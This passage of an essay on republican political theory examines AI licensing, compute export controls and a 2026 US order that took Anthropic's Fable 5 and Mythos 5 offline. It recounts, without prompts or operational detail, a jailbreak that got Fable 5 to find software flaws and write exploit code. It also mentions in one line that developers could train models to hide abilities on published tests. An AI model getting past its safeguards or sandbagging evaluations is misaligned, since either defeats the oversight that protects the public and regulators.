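This is convincing about drivers but only partly convincing about voters. Voters who dislike small AI laboratories could use one of Pettit's own procedures, an election, to choose a party that promises to close them all. Limits on what the winners could do would then have to protect the laboratories, such as a constitutional rule that the law must treat like cases alike, and judges independent enough to enforce it. Pettit requires limits of this kind too. His reply shows that the public need not dominate individuals,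 but whether it does depends on what its procedures allow.

For AI licensing, this suggests that voters should be able to change the licensing criteria and remove the minister responsible, but not decide a named company's application. A referendum on whether to license one company's model would give voters the power over that company that Simpson says they already have, though it might look democratically accountable.

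### Who has a claim

Licensing decisions affect people other than the applicant. If an agency withdraws the licence for a model that a rural clinic uses to translate for its patients, both the developer and the clinic lose an option. By Pettit's definition the agency interferes with both, so both have a claim to some control over it.

People exposed to a model's risks have a different kind of claim, because an agency that approves a dangerous model doesn't take any option away from them. But the developer may dominate them, since Pettit counts the power to act with negligent indifference to others' interests as a source of domination. He thinks people in this position can complain that the state failed to protect them, even if the state is only a bystander. A licensing system that took input only from developers would therefore fail many of the people with a claim on it.

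Within one country, members of all these groups can vote, but foreigners who are developers, users or people at risk cannot. A patient in Nairobi may depend on an American model, or on a hospital that criminals could attack with one. The patient's own government can't inspect the model before its release, so the patient may want American officials to be stricter. A developer in the same city may want them to be more lenient.

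### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, during its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered exports of model weights and would have extended US licensing of advanced chips to most of the world. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, kept easy access. Countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could get almost nothing. The middle tier held all other countries, including India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland. Each country in that tier was capped at roughly 50,000 of the leading chips of the time, with separate arrangements for small orders and approved data-centre companies.

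A company in Warsaw that wanted to build a large data centre would have competed with other buyers in Poland for chips under the national cap, while a rival in Lyon, in the same European single market, would not. Nobody in Poland had a vote on the rule. The Commerce Department invited comments, including from abroad, but only after it had issued the rule, and it had no duty to give Polish claims the same weight as American ones. So the company could not have regarded its position as tough luck in Pettit's sense.

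Two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule. One reason it gave was that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. This was good news for Poland, but it left the country in the position of a slave with a kind master, because the officials who withdrew the cap could impose another, and Poles had no more control over them than before.

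The rule took an option away from foreigners by forbidding private companies to sell chips to willing buyers, and it reached many chips made outside the United States with American technology. This weakens the objection that a country does not dominate foreigners by keeping its chips at home. The objection resembles Pettit's view that a state does not straightforwardly dominate people by refusing them entry, though it might dominate them by imposing laws on them. The comparison would be fairly close if the US government made chips in its own factories and declined to sell them. How much the lost option matters is a separate question, since owning a very large number of chips is not a basic liberty, though using AI at work may be becoming one.

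### Three ways to give foreigners control

The most demanding proposal applies the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. For compute controls, this would require an international body to set the caps, with votes for people in every country that wants chips and every country at risk from what others might do with them. That would include nearly everyone alive, so each person's share would be about one in eight billion, and the tiny-share objection would return in its most extreme form. Voters would also find it much harder to resist a world body that ignored them, because they would have to coordinate across languages and borders, and some of their governments would punish them for protesting. Ingham and Lovett say that a political conception of freedom shouldn't be "hopelessly demanding", and this requirement seems to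 be, since no export control has ever met it.

Alternatively, foreigners could rely on their own governments. Poles control the Polish government, which could negotiate a treaty about chips with the United States. The Diffusion Rule offered a weak version of this, since a government could double its country's cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with American policy, but it had no control over the terms of that offer. A treaty would have to bind the United States as well, by stating how it assigns countries to tiers and letting an independent body settle disputes, and it would have to be hard to leave. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make equipment that chip factories need, could probably bargain for such terms. Kenya would need to join with many other countries to have a chance.

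Treaties help people much less when their own governments don't answer to them. If the United States and China agreed on a chip quota, this might give China's leaders some control over American policy, but it would give a researcher in Shanghai no control over either government. Compute controls affect people in her position most.

She could, however, have a right of challenge without a vote. Simpson notes that elections aren't strictly essential on Pettit's account, provided that people have equal influence and would resist if the government ignored them. Foreigners would meet neither condition, but they could still be guaranteed a hearing. For compute controls, this would mean publishing the criteria for each tier, giving reasons for refusals, and letting a foreign buyer or user take a case to a tribunal that could overturn the decision. The researcher in Shanghai would then have a chance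 to show that chips sold to her university wouldn't reach the Chinese military, though the tribunal might still decide that they would.

This system would do fairly well by Pettit's 1997 account, which relies heavily on contestation. It would fall short of his 2012 account, because foreigners would have no share in writing the criteria and American legislators could abolish the tribunal at any time. A treaty guaranteeing access to the tribunal would make abolishing it harder. With both the tribunal and the treaty, foreigners would have less control than Americans but far more than the Diffusion Rule gave them, and neither would require a world electorate.

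## The US order that took two AI models offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to two American AI models by sending a letter to the company that made them. Within hours, the company had turned both models off worldwide. By contrast, when the Biden administration capped chip exports to Poland, it published the rule, so buyers there could at least look up the cap.

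### Eighteen days

On 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order inviting AI developers to show their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary, and the law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the order expressly disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

On 9 June the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company therefore gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners for defensive work. The public got Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking). According to Reuters'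 *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before the release.

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. On Friday 12 June, officials who had learned of this telephoned Anthropic. At 5:21 that afternoon the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter's main demand. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed a licence before exporting either model to any destination or giving any "foreign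 person" access, "wherever located". The term covers roughly everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's own staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for all of them, including Americans.

Two weeks of meetings followed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and to its foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

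Lutnick attached terms to lifting the controls. Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that the detailed terms remain undisclosed. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. On the day he lifted the controls, Lutnick wrote on social media that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The word "approve" suggests licensing, which an executive order had disclaimed four weeks earlier.

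### "Is informed" letters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, usually sets out in public regulations which goods need a licence and for which destinations. It can also tell one company, in a confidential "is informed" letter, that particular exports need a licence. The requirement takes effect at once. The bureau doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments first, though agencies normally do both when they make rules.

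*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) reports that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, often before it issued a public restriction. The letters suit that purpose because officials can act in a day, the suspected buyer gets no warning to stock up, and the seller loses only some of its customers.

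The letter to Anthropic was much broader because it named no buyer and covered every foreign national in the world. Secrecy also made little sense, since Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, who would notice when it went offline. The public learned of the order from Anthropic's announcement, and could read the letter four days later only because Bloomberg had obtained a copy.

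### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) send an "is informed" letter when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. The bureau's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) created these controls to carry out a law that requires the president to control exports connected with foreign military intelligence services. The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

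The most obvious difficulty is that the Bureau of Industry and Security regulation doesn't list Canada or Japan, which Lutnick's letter covered. It names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela and, by reference to another list, a few others such as Iran and North Korea. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that officials had some public evidence for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but says that using this provision to require a licence for every foreigner has no precedent. A defender could rightly reply that a Russian intelligence officer can easily pose as a customer in Toronto. But the regulation, as it stood in 2024, also told officials to review applications with a presumption of denial, which, taken literally, would have applied even to an application to serve a school in Toronto.

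Lawyers also doubt that using a model counts as exporting it. A Fable 5 user receives replies to prompts, but the model stays on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with BIS's treatment of software. Showing a foreign national in the United States source code, which programmers write, counts as an export, but showing them object code, the version a computer runs, does not. This holds even though engineers can sometimes work back from object code to the source. Commerce could answer that foreign companies can train a rival model on many of Fable 5's replies, a technique called distillation. But the replies reveal the model only indirectly and with a lot of effort, much as object code reveals source code.

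BIS's past practice is also awkward for the government. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

It is also unclear whether a model is "technology" in the legal sense, which means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick did not say what the other item was. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that some of a model's outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), written before the letter was public, he called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He thought it applied most clearly to control of the model's weights. But the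 only foreigners affected by that control would be Anthropic's own employees, including some of the researchers the company might need to fix the flaw.

These doubts matter to republicans because statutes are one way the public controls a department. If officials can extend their powers by reading a statute broadly in a private letter, legislators never get to decide whether officials should have those powers. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

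### What each side says happened

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still co-chaired the president's council on science and technology, gave the administration's account on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way round the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks said officials then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. He argued that a bypass enabling someone to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export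 controls on latest AI models* (2026) blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns.

Anthropic's account differs in emphasis on almost every point. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company called the jailbreak narrow and said it consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic later reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

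Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards were supposed to block, and that Anthropic kept the model online until the letter arrived. They disagree about how serious the flaw was and whether Anthropic refused to act. If Anthropic asked for evidence before withdrawing the model, both sides could be describing the same phone call.

The public evidence on how serious the jailbreak was favours Anthropic, although much of it comes from Anthropic. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cites Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, who had seen Amazon's findings and thought the prompts were designed for defensive work. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. But even if this jailbreak produced nothing special, the next one might. Researchers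 had got past the safeguards within three days of release, and a stronger model lay behind those safeguards. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

In its statement announcing the shutdown, Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous models in an essay two days earlier. Anthropic had a commercial interest in objecting to the procedure, but republican theorists would make much the same objection on behalf of a company they disliked.

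### Standard, reasons, review and equal treatment

Lovett's and Pettit's tests together raise four questions about the June order: whether it followed a published standard, whether officials gave reasons for it, whether anyone independent could review it promptly, and whether officials treated like cases alike.

Anthropic could not tell from anything Commerce had published what would get a model recalled. The phrase "unacceptable risk" was public, but no public rule stated how bad a jailbreak had to be, or how much a model had to add to what attackers could already do. Anthropic says the industry has no agreed way to measure this either, and has proposed scoring jailbreaks on factors such as how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools. Lutnick's letter of 30 June gave no criteria for reimposing the controls. Officials may have had an internal standard, but a company can't follow a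 standard it hasn't seen. Trump's executive order asked officials to develop benchmarks for deciding which models the voluntary scheme covers, but through a classified process.

Lutnick justified the order by saying that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, but he gave no facts to support this. Sacks gave a fuller explanation on social media, and Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick twelve questions, including what the factual basis was for the military-intelligence finding and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. It isn't clear whether he answered. The two accounts depend most on what officials told Anthropic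 by telephone, and the public doesn't know exactly what that was.

The record on independent review is clearer. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and didn't need to, S&P Global (2026) reports. If Anthropic had applied for a licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments would normally have had a say, but they all answer to the same president. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the centre's researchers found them extraordinarily strong. It is not known whether the centre examined Amazon's jailbreak before the order. Congress has exempted export controls from the usual form of court review.

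The dispute therefore ended in a negotiation, which Anthropic was well placed to conduct because it was worth more than $900 billion and could send senior technical staff to Washington for as long as needed. The laboratory with six employees would have had almost nothing to offer, which is why Pettit's 1997 conditions call for debate rather than bargaining.

Equal treatment is the hardest to judge. Officials also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners. OpenAI complied but said this shouldn't become the long-term default. But Anthropic is the only developer known to have received an order backed by criminal penalties, though there could be others, since "is informed" letters are confidential. Officials could say that Fable 5 was a special case because of the stronger model behind its safeguards. That would be a good answer if they had judged rival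 models by the same standard, and the House members asked whether they had.

Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the June order. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and a federal judge has found that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Sacks denied any connection between the designation and the order. No public document shows that he was wrong, but a published standard and an independent reviewer would have made the suspicion much easier to test.

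The order also treated very different foreigners alike, cutting off a hospital in Ottawa's access on the same terms as the Russian army's. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who called the move "baffling" because the administration had been willing to loosen controls on chips for China.

### Whether the order was right

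On the public record, the order fails the tests of a published standard and independent review, and does poorly on giving reasons. Its fairness to Anthropic remains uncertain. It could still have been the right decision for safety. Suppose the government had secret evidence that a foreign intelligence service was already using the jailbreak to attack hospitals. Turning Fable 5 off that evening might then have saved lives, but Anthropic would still have been subject to a power that neither it nor the public could check, just as a slave is still subject to a kindly master who is right about what is good for him.

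Lifting the controls doesn't settle the matter either, because Commerce may have concluded that the new classifier had fixed a serious flaw or that the flaw had never been serious. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that it is still unclear how much an alleged China link or competitive pressure contributed.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless (2026) puts the government's case well. If officials think a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop the export first and assess the technical merits later. Republican theorists can accept that, since an agency facing a real emergency can't hold a hearing first. But Anthropic had not agreed beforehand on when the restriction would end, and nobody outside the government ever ruled on the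 technical merits. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they don't follow the voluntary process. A developer that cooperates after hearing this may never receive a letter, but it will be cooperating with an agency that could send one at any time.

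## Licence criteria and the discretion they leave to officials

A developer that cooperates with officials because it fears a letter from them has already changed its behaviour, even though no official has refused it anything. Republican thinkers have worried about this effect of unchecked power for centuries, and one of their best-known complaints is about a licensing law.

### Pleasing the licenser

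In June 1643 the English Parliament ordered that nobody could print a book or pamphlet without a licenser's consent. The poet John Milton attacked the order the following year in his pamphlet *Areopagitica*. He recalled meeting scholars in Italy, where the Inquisition licensed books and was holding the elderly Galileo prisoner for his astronomy. The scholars told him that Italians had written nothing but "flattery and fustian" (fustian is pompous, empty prose) for years.

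In *What does it mean to be a free person?*, Skinner (2008) takes passages like this to make a general claim that people who realise they live at someone else's mercy start to censor themselves, even if that person never interferes with them. They do whatever lowers the risk of trouble and avoid whatever might cause annoyance, so they have fewer choices. Milton took the idea from the Roman historians Sallust and Tacitus. Sallust thought that the subjects of kings hid their best talents because kings envied outstanding people.

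If this is right, a low refusal rate is poor evidence that a licensing office is harmless. Suppose an AI office approves 98 of every 100 applications. The 98 models may have been safe, or developers may have learned what the officials like. The office's records would not show that a developer might have trained its model to avoid criticising the government, hired the director's former deputy, or kept quiet about a testing rule it thinks is foolish, all to please them.

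Milton did not think better licensers would solve the problem. Even an unusually wise licenser would eventually be replaced, and while in office his commission would oblige him to pass only what people commonly accepted. Milton also expected good candidates to avoid the job because it meant constantly reading bad manuscripts. An author who thought of improvements during printing would have to return to the licenser for each one, perhaps a dozen times for one book. A developer that updates its model every few weeks would face a similar burden.

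In *John Milton, Areopagitica*, Dzelzainis reads Milton's pamphlet as a republican argument. On this reading, an author is unfree even if the licenser changes nothing, because publication still depends on the licenser's discretion. This explains why Milton opposed licensing but was content for the law to punish seditious or libellous books after publication. Dzelzainis classes that punishment as interference without domination, because it follows due process of law.

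Milton's solution doesn't transfer easily to AI. An executioner could burn most copies of a libellous book, but no court could retrieve a model's weights once thousands of people had downloaded them. Anyone who accepts licensing for that reason still needs to limit the licenser's discretion, and American judges have spent decades working out how to do so.

### Parade permits and newspaper racks

In 1963 Birmingham, Alabama, required a permit for marches, and city commissioners could refuse one whenever they thought that public welfare, safety, decency, morals or convenience, among other things, required it. That spring the minister Fred Shuttlesworth sent someone to ask for a permit, and a commissioner told her, "I will picket you over to the City Jail." A week later, on Good Friday, Shuttlesworth helped lead 52 people on an orderly civil rights march, and the police arrested them for marching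 without a permit.

In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned Fred Shuttlesworth's conviction and said that a law requiring a licence for speech must give officials "narrow, objective, and definite standards". The Court didn't define the three words separately, but its reasoning suggests a meaning for each. A narrow standard covers only the concern that justifies the licence, which in Birmingham was the use of the streets. An objective standard doesn't depend on an official's own ideas of decency or welfare. A definite standard lets applicants know beforehand what they must do.

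The standard also has to exist when officials use it. In 1967 Alabama's highest court reinterpreted Birmingham's law as an even-handed traffic rule. The US Supreme Court replied that the city's commissioners had plainly not treated it as one in 1963. An AI agency that refused to license a model before working out its criteria would be open to the same objection.

In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an Ohio law that let a mayor decide which publishers could put newspaper racks on public property. The Court allowed a newspaper to challenge the law without first applying for a permit. It said unlimited discretion "intimidates parties into censoring their own speech", even if officials never abuse it. A newspaper that needed a permit quickly, for example, might endorse the mayor at the next election. The Court added that without standards,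 judges can't easily tell an honest refusal from a vindictive one, because an official can invent a respectable reason afterwards.

The mayor of Lakewood had to give reasons for denying a permit, but the Court gave this little weight because he could simply write that the permit was "not in the public interest". The city asked the Court to presume that he would act in good faith, and the Court replied that its rule disallowed that presumption. Republicans likewise reject the defence that a master is kind. The city could have cured the defect by writing limits into the law, or by showing that a binding interpretation or a well-established practice already supplied them.

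The dissenting justices thought the rule shouldn't apply to something the city could ban altogether. The majority disagreed, citing two cases about sound trucks, which are vans carrying loudspeakers. In 1948 the Court had struck down a law that required the police chief's permission to use one. Seven months later it upheld a complete ban. Unlike a complete ban, a permit law that gives the police chief a free hand lets him silence only the people he dislikes. This matters for AI because people sometimes argue that a government entitled to prohibit very large models must also be entitled to license them as it pleases.

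The constitutional rule covers only laws closely connected with expression. The Court said that someone refused a building permit must usually wait until officials actually misuse their discretion before suing. American law has not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as expression. In 1999 a federal appeals panel applied the rule against export licences for encryption source code, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Republican theory has no such limit, because an applicant can depend on an official's goodwill whatever the licence is for. The dependence matters more, though, where a basic liberty is at stake.

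The Court also tolerates some discretion. In 2002 it upheld Chicago's rules for large events in parks, which listed thirteen grounds for refusing a permit but let officials grant one even when a ground applied. It said judges could deal with favouritism if a pattern appeared, but civic republicans would want a remedy before then.

### "The public interest" on television

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) grants and renews station licences according to the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", although the Court found the phrase "public interest" so empty in Lakewood. The Supreme Court accepted the broadcasting standard in 1943, partly because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one. Later rules and rulings have made the standard more specific, and the statute that sets it also forbids the commission to censor programmes.

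On 17 September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, criticised the comedian Jimmy Kimmel for remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," Carr said on a podcast, adding that there would be more work for the FCC if companies did not act. Within hours Nexstar, which owns many local stations, said it would stop showing Kimmel's programme. Nexstar needed the FCC's approval to buy a rival for $6.2 billion. Kimmel's network, ABC, then suspended the programme and brought it back six days later.

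The FCC had not revoked a licence or issued any order about the programme. Nexstar said the FCC had not influenced its decision, and Carr denied threatening anyone's licence. Both may have been telling the truth, since many viewers were angry with Kimmel. But outsiders had no way to check, and because the companies acted without an order, there was no official decision for a court to set aside.

Developers under an AI licensing law would be in a similar position to Nexstar, because they would need permission again for each major model. In Lakewood, where publishers had to renew their permits every year, the Court saw a danger that the mayor could judge each application by what the newspaper had already printed. A developer that criticised the licensing office would likewise have reason to worry about its next application.

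### Computing thresholds

Lawmakers must decide who has to apply for an AI licence and on what grounds officials may refuse one. A computing threshold mainly settles who has to apply, by requiring a licence for any model whose training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup> operations to decide which models are subject to extra duties, and a Biden administration order used 10<sup>26</sup> for a duty to report.

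Developers can calculate the number of operations before training starts. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second perform 10<sup>19</sup> a second together, and would reach 10<sup>26</sup> in 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days. An inspector can check the result against records of chips and electricity, which makes this standard more objective and definite than most in AI.

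But the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. A small model trained on data about viruses may help an attacker more than a huge one trained on film scripts. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 10<sup>25</sup> in two years. It would be just as dangerous but well under the threshold.

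Officials would still have to decide which operations to count. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, then improves it six months later with another 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The model crosses the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold only if officials add the two. They would also have to decide whether to count the operations a larger model used to write some of the training data. Published counting rules would settle most of these cases.

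A harder problem is who sets the numerical threshold and who can change it. If the legislature writes it into the statute, officials can't move it to suit a friend, but it may be out of date within a few years. If the agency can revise it, officials regain some of the discretion that a fixed threshold removes. When only three companies train models near the threshold, setting it comes close to choosing which of them need a licence, since officials could place it just below one company's next model and just above its rival's. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring the agency to announce changes in advance and apply them only to training that starts afterwards. Letting officials designate individual models below the threshold, as the EU does, would undo much of this protection.

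### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help, which is much closer to what people fear. It is also fairer to the laboratory with six employees, because officials would have no grounds to refuse a licence for a weak model, although the laboratory would still have to pay for the tests.

The result depends heavily on how officials design the test. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a particular network on any one attempt. If attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 40% for ten attempts and over 99% for a hundred. If the legal criterion is whether the model "can" break in, whoever chooses *n* decides the answer. The tester also chooses which tools the model gets, how long it has, and whether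 its safeguards are switched on.

Officials also need a baseline for comparison. A model that can produce an exploit has a dangerous ability, but it adds little to what attackers already have if much weaker models can produce the same exploit, as Anthropic said of Fable 5 in June. Whether the model should fail depends on whether the law tests for the ability itself or for what the model adds, and officials shouldn't be free to choose between these tests after seeing the result.

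Publishing the test would make the standard definite, but developers could then train a model to fail those tasks while keeping the ability. Keeping the test secret prevents this but leaves applicants unable to tell whether officials treated them fairly. Examination boards handle a similar problem reasonably well by publishing the syllabus, the marking scheme and past papers, and keeping only the next paper secret. An AI office could do the same, then show each applicant its results and let a second laboratory repeat the test. Some tasks, such as those involving biological weapons, would have to stay secret, so applicants would depend on an outside examiner with a security clearance.

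Borderline results also need a rule. If a model fails when it completes at least ten of fifty tasks, and it completes ten on Monday and nine on Tuesday, somebody has to decide which day counts. The law can settle this in advance by fixing the number of runs and specifying who gets the benefit of the doubt.

### A general finding of unacceptable risk

Lawmakers could instead let officials refuse any model that poses an unacceptable risk. This would cover dangers nobody has written a test for. If a new model turned out to be very good at persuading bank staff to transfer money, officials with only a hacking test would have to approve it.

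The phrase requires officials to judge both how likely the harm is and how much harm people should tolerate. It is narrower than Birmingham's list, which included morals and convenience, but an applicant would not find it much easier to predict the decision. Officials could reach opposite conclusions about two similar models and give sincere reasons for both.

Lawmakers can narrow the phrase by naming the harms that count, such as attacks on hospitals or power grids, and by requiring officials to state their evidence and compare the model with tools attackers already have. The agency could then publish guidelines that bind it, which the Court accepted in Lakewood as one way to limit discretion. Officials would still have to weigh the factors against one another. A general finding is therefore easier to defend as a temporary reserve power than as the ordinary ground for refusal, provided the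 law limits how long officials can hold a model back. The Supreme Court required such a limit for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

### Controls built into chips

Engineers have proposed chips that would enforce some rules automatically. A chip could report its approximate location, which would help officials detect smuggling. It could be limited to connecting with a set number of other chips, which would make large training runs harder. Or it could need a digital licence that expires every few months, and slow down or stop if nobody renewed it.

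A fixed limit on connections removes discretion over individual cases. Every buyer gets the same chip, so a company that criticised the government faces the same limit as any other. The limit would do well on Lovett's test, which requires effective rules that everyone knows. But suppose a hospital needs to connect more chips than the limit allows in order to study cancer scans. An official could hear the hospital's case and make an exception, but a chip can't. If the law provides no official who can, the hospital has nowhere to take its complaint, whereas the newspaper in Lakewood could have appealed to the city council.

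Yang (2024) argues in *Taming the Machine* that a bureaucracy can dominate people even if its staff follow impartial rules exactly, because whoever controls the rules may be under no control. Its subjects feel ruled by a machine, though particular people decide how it works. For chips, those people are the engineers who write the software and the officials who tell them what to write.

Expiring licences increase the danger, since whoever issues the renewals could shut down a data centre by doing nothing. Enforcing licences through software takes discretion away from hundreds of junior officials and gives much of it to a few people with digital keys. To satisfy republicans, a law would at least have to specify who may change the software and on what grounds, and give buyers an official who could order exceptions according to set criteria.

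### Who decides how safe is safe enough

All of these criteria require someone to decide how much risk to accept. Richardson argues in *Democratic Autonomy* that legislatures leave agencies much more than technical questions about means, and he rejects as naive the view that legislatures make such decisions and agencies only work out how to carry them out. Suppose a statute requires an agency to prevent unreasonable risks from AI while protecting innovation. When the agency picks a threshold, it decides how many rural clinics should go without a useful translation model to make an attack on a power grid slightly less likely. The statute doesn't settle that trade-off, so officials are setting ends as well as means.

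Richardson regards this discretion as a threat of domination by the bureaucracy. Officials have far more say than other citizens over a decision that binds everyone, and citizens never voted to give them that power. Cost-benefit analysis, which many agencies use to show that they are merely calculating, does not remove the problem, and Richardson warns against relying on it. If officials put the chance that a model will cause a disaster at one in 10,000 and the cost of the disaster at $100 billion, the expected cost is $10 million. If delaying the model would cost $12 million, they should approve it on this analysis. But someone had to choose a price for the lives lost to reach the $100 billion, and the public might not be willing to take that risk at any price.

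Richardson would bring public reasoning into the agency. He argues that citizens should take an effective part in making its rules, through fair deliberation that aims at the truth and at compromises people can accept on principle. An AI agency would publish its proposed threshold with its reasons and hear from small laboratories, clinics and people exposed to attacks. It would then have to answer their objections or change the rule. The laboratory with six employees might accept a strict test in exchange for public money to pay for it. It would then have helped make the rule, which a court enforcing the rule could not let it do. This remedy is weaker if only the largest companies can afford to take part, and agencies can become too close to the industries they regulate.

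The most serious practical objection is that rulemaking is slow. American agencies often take more than a year to make a major rule, while AI companies release new models every few months. By the time an agency finished a careful public debate about a computing threshold, developers might no longer need that much computation. Developers would also exploit gaps in a rigid rule, for instance by using just under 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Yang adds a more general reason to distrust rigid rules, which is that written law can never settle everything front-line officials must decide, and a republican state needs their judgment to achieve its own aims. Yang therefore wants legislators, officials and citizens to keep working out the common interest while officials carry out the law, and wants officials to have the right virtues, though republicans will be uneasy about relying on virtue.

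A law can let officials act quickly and still keep published criteria. The legislature could name the harms that count and let the agency revise the numerical criteria every six months through a short public process, with each revision applying to everyone. A senior official could keep the power to hold back a model for a few weeks, on stated facts, if it presents a danger no test covers. That power would still be discretionary. Most developers could plan around the published criteria if officials used it once in five years, but if they used it on every third model, developers would focus less on the criteria and more on the official.

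## Review by courts

A developer who thinks an official has ignored the published criteria can seek judicial review, in which a judge examines whether the decision was lawful and can set it aside. This form of contestation gives people some control over a licensing office only under several conditions. Somebody affected must be entitled to sue, and the office must have recorded its reasons so that the judge can examine them. The judge must be willing to disagree with officials and able to order a useful remedy. The ruling must also come while the licence still matters. American export-control law, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June, is weak on most of these conditions.

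### Film censors

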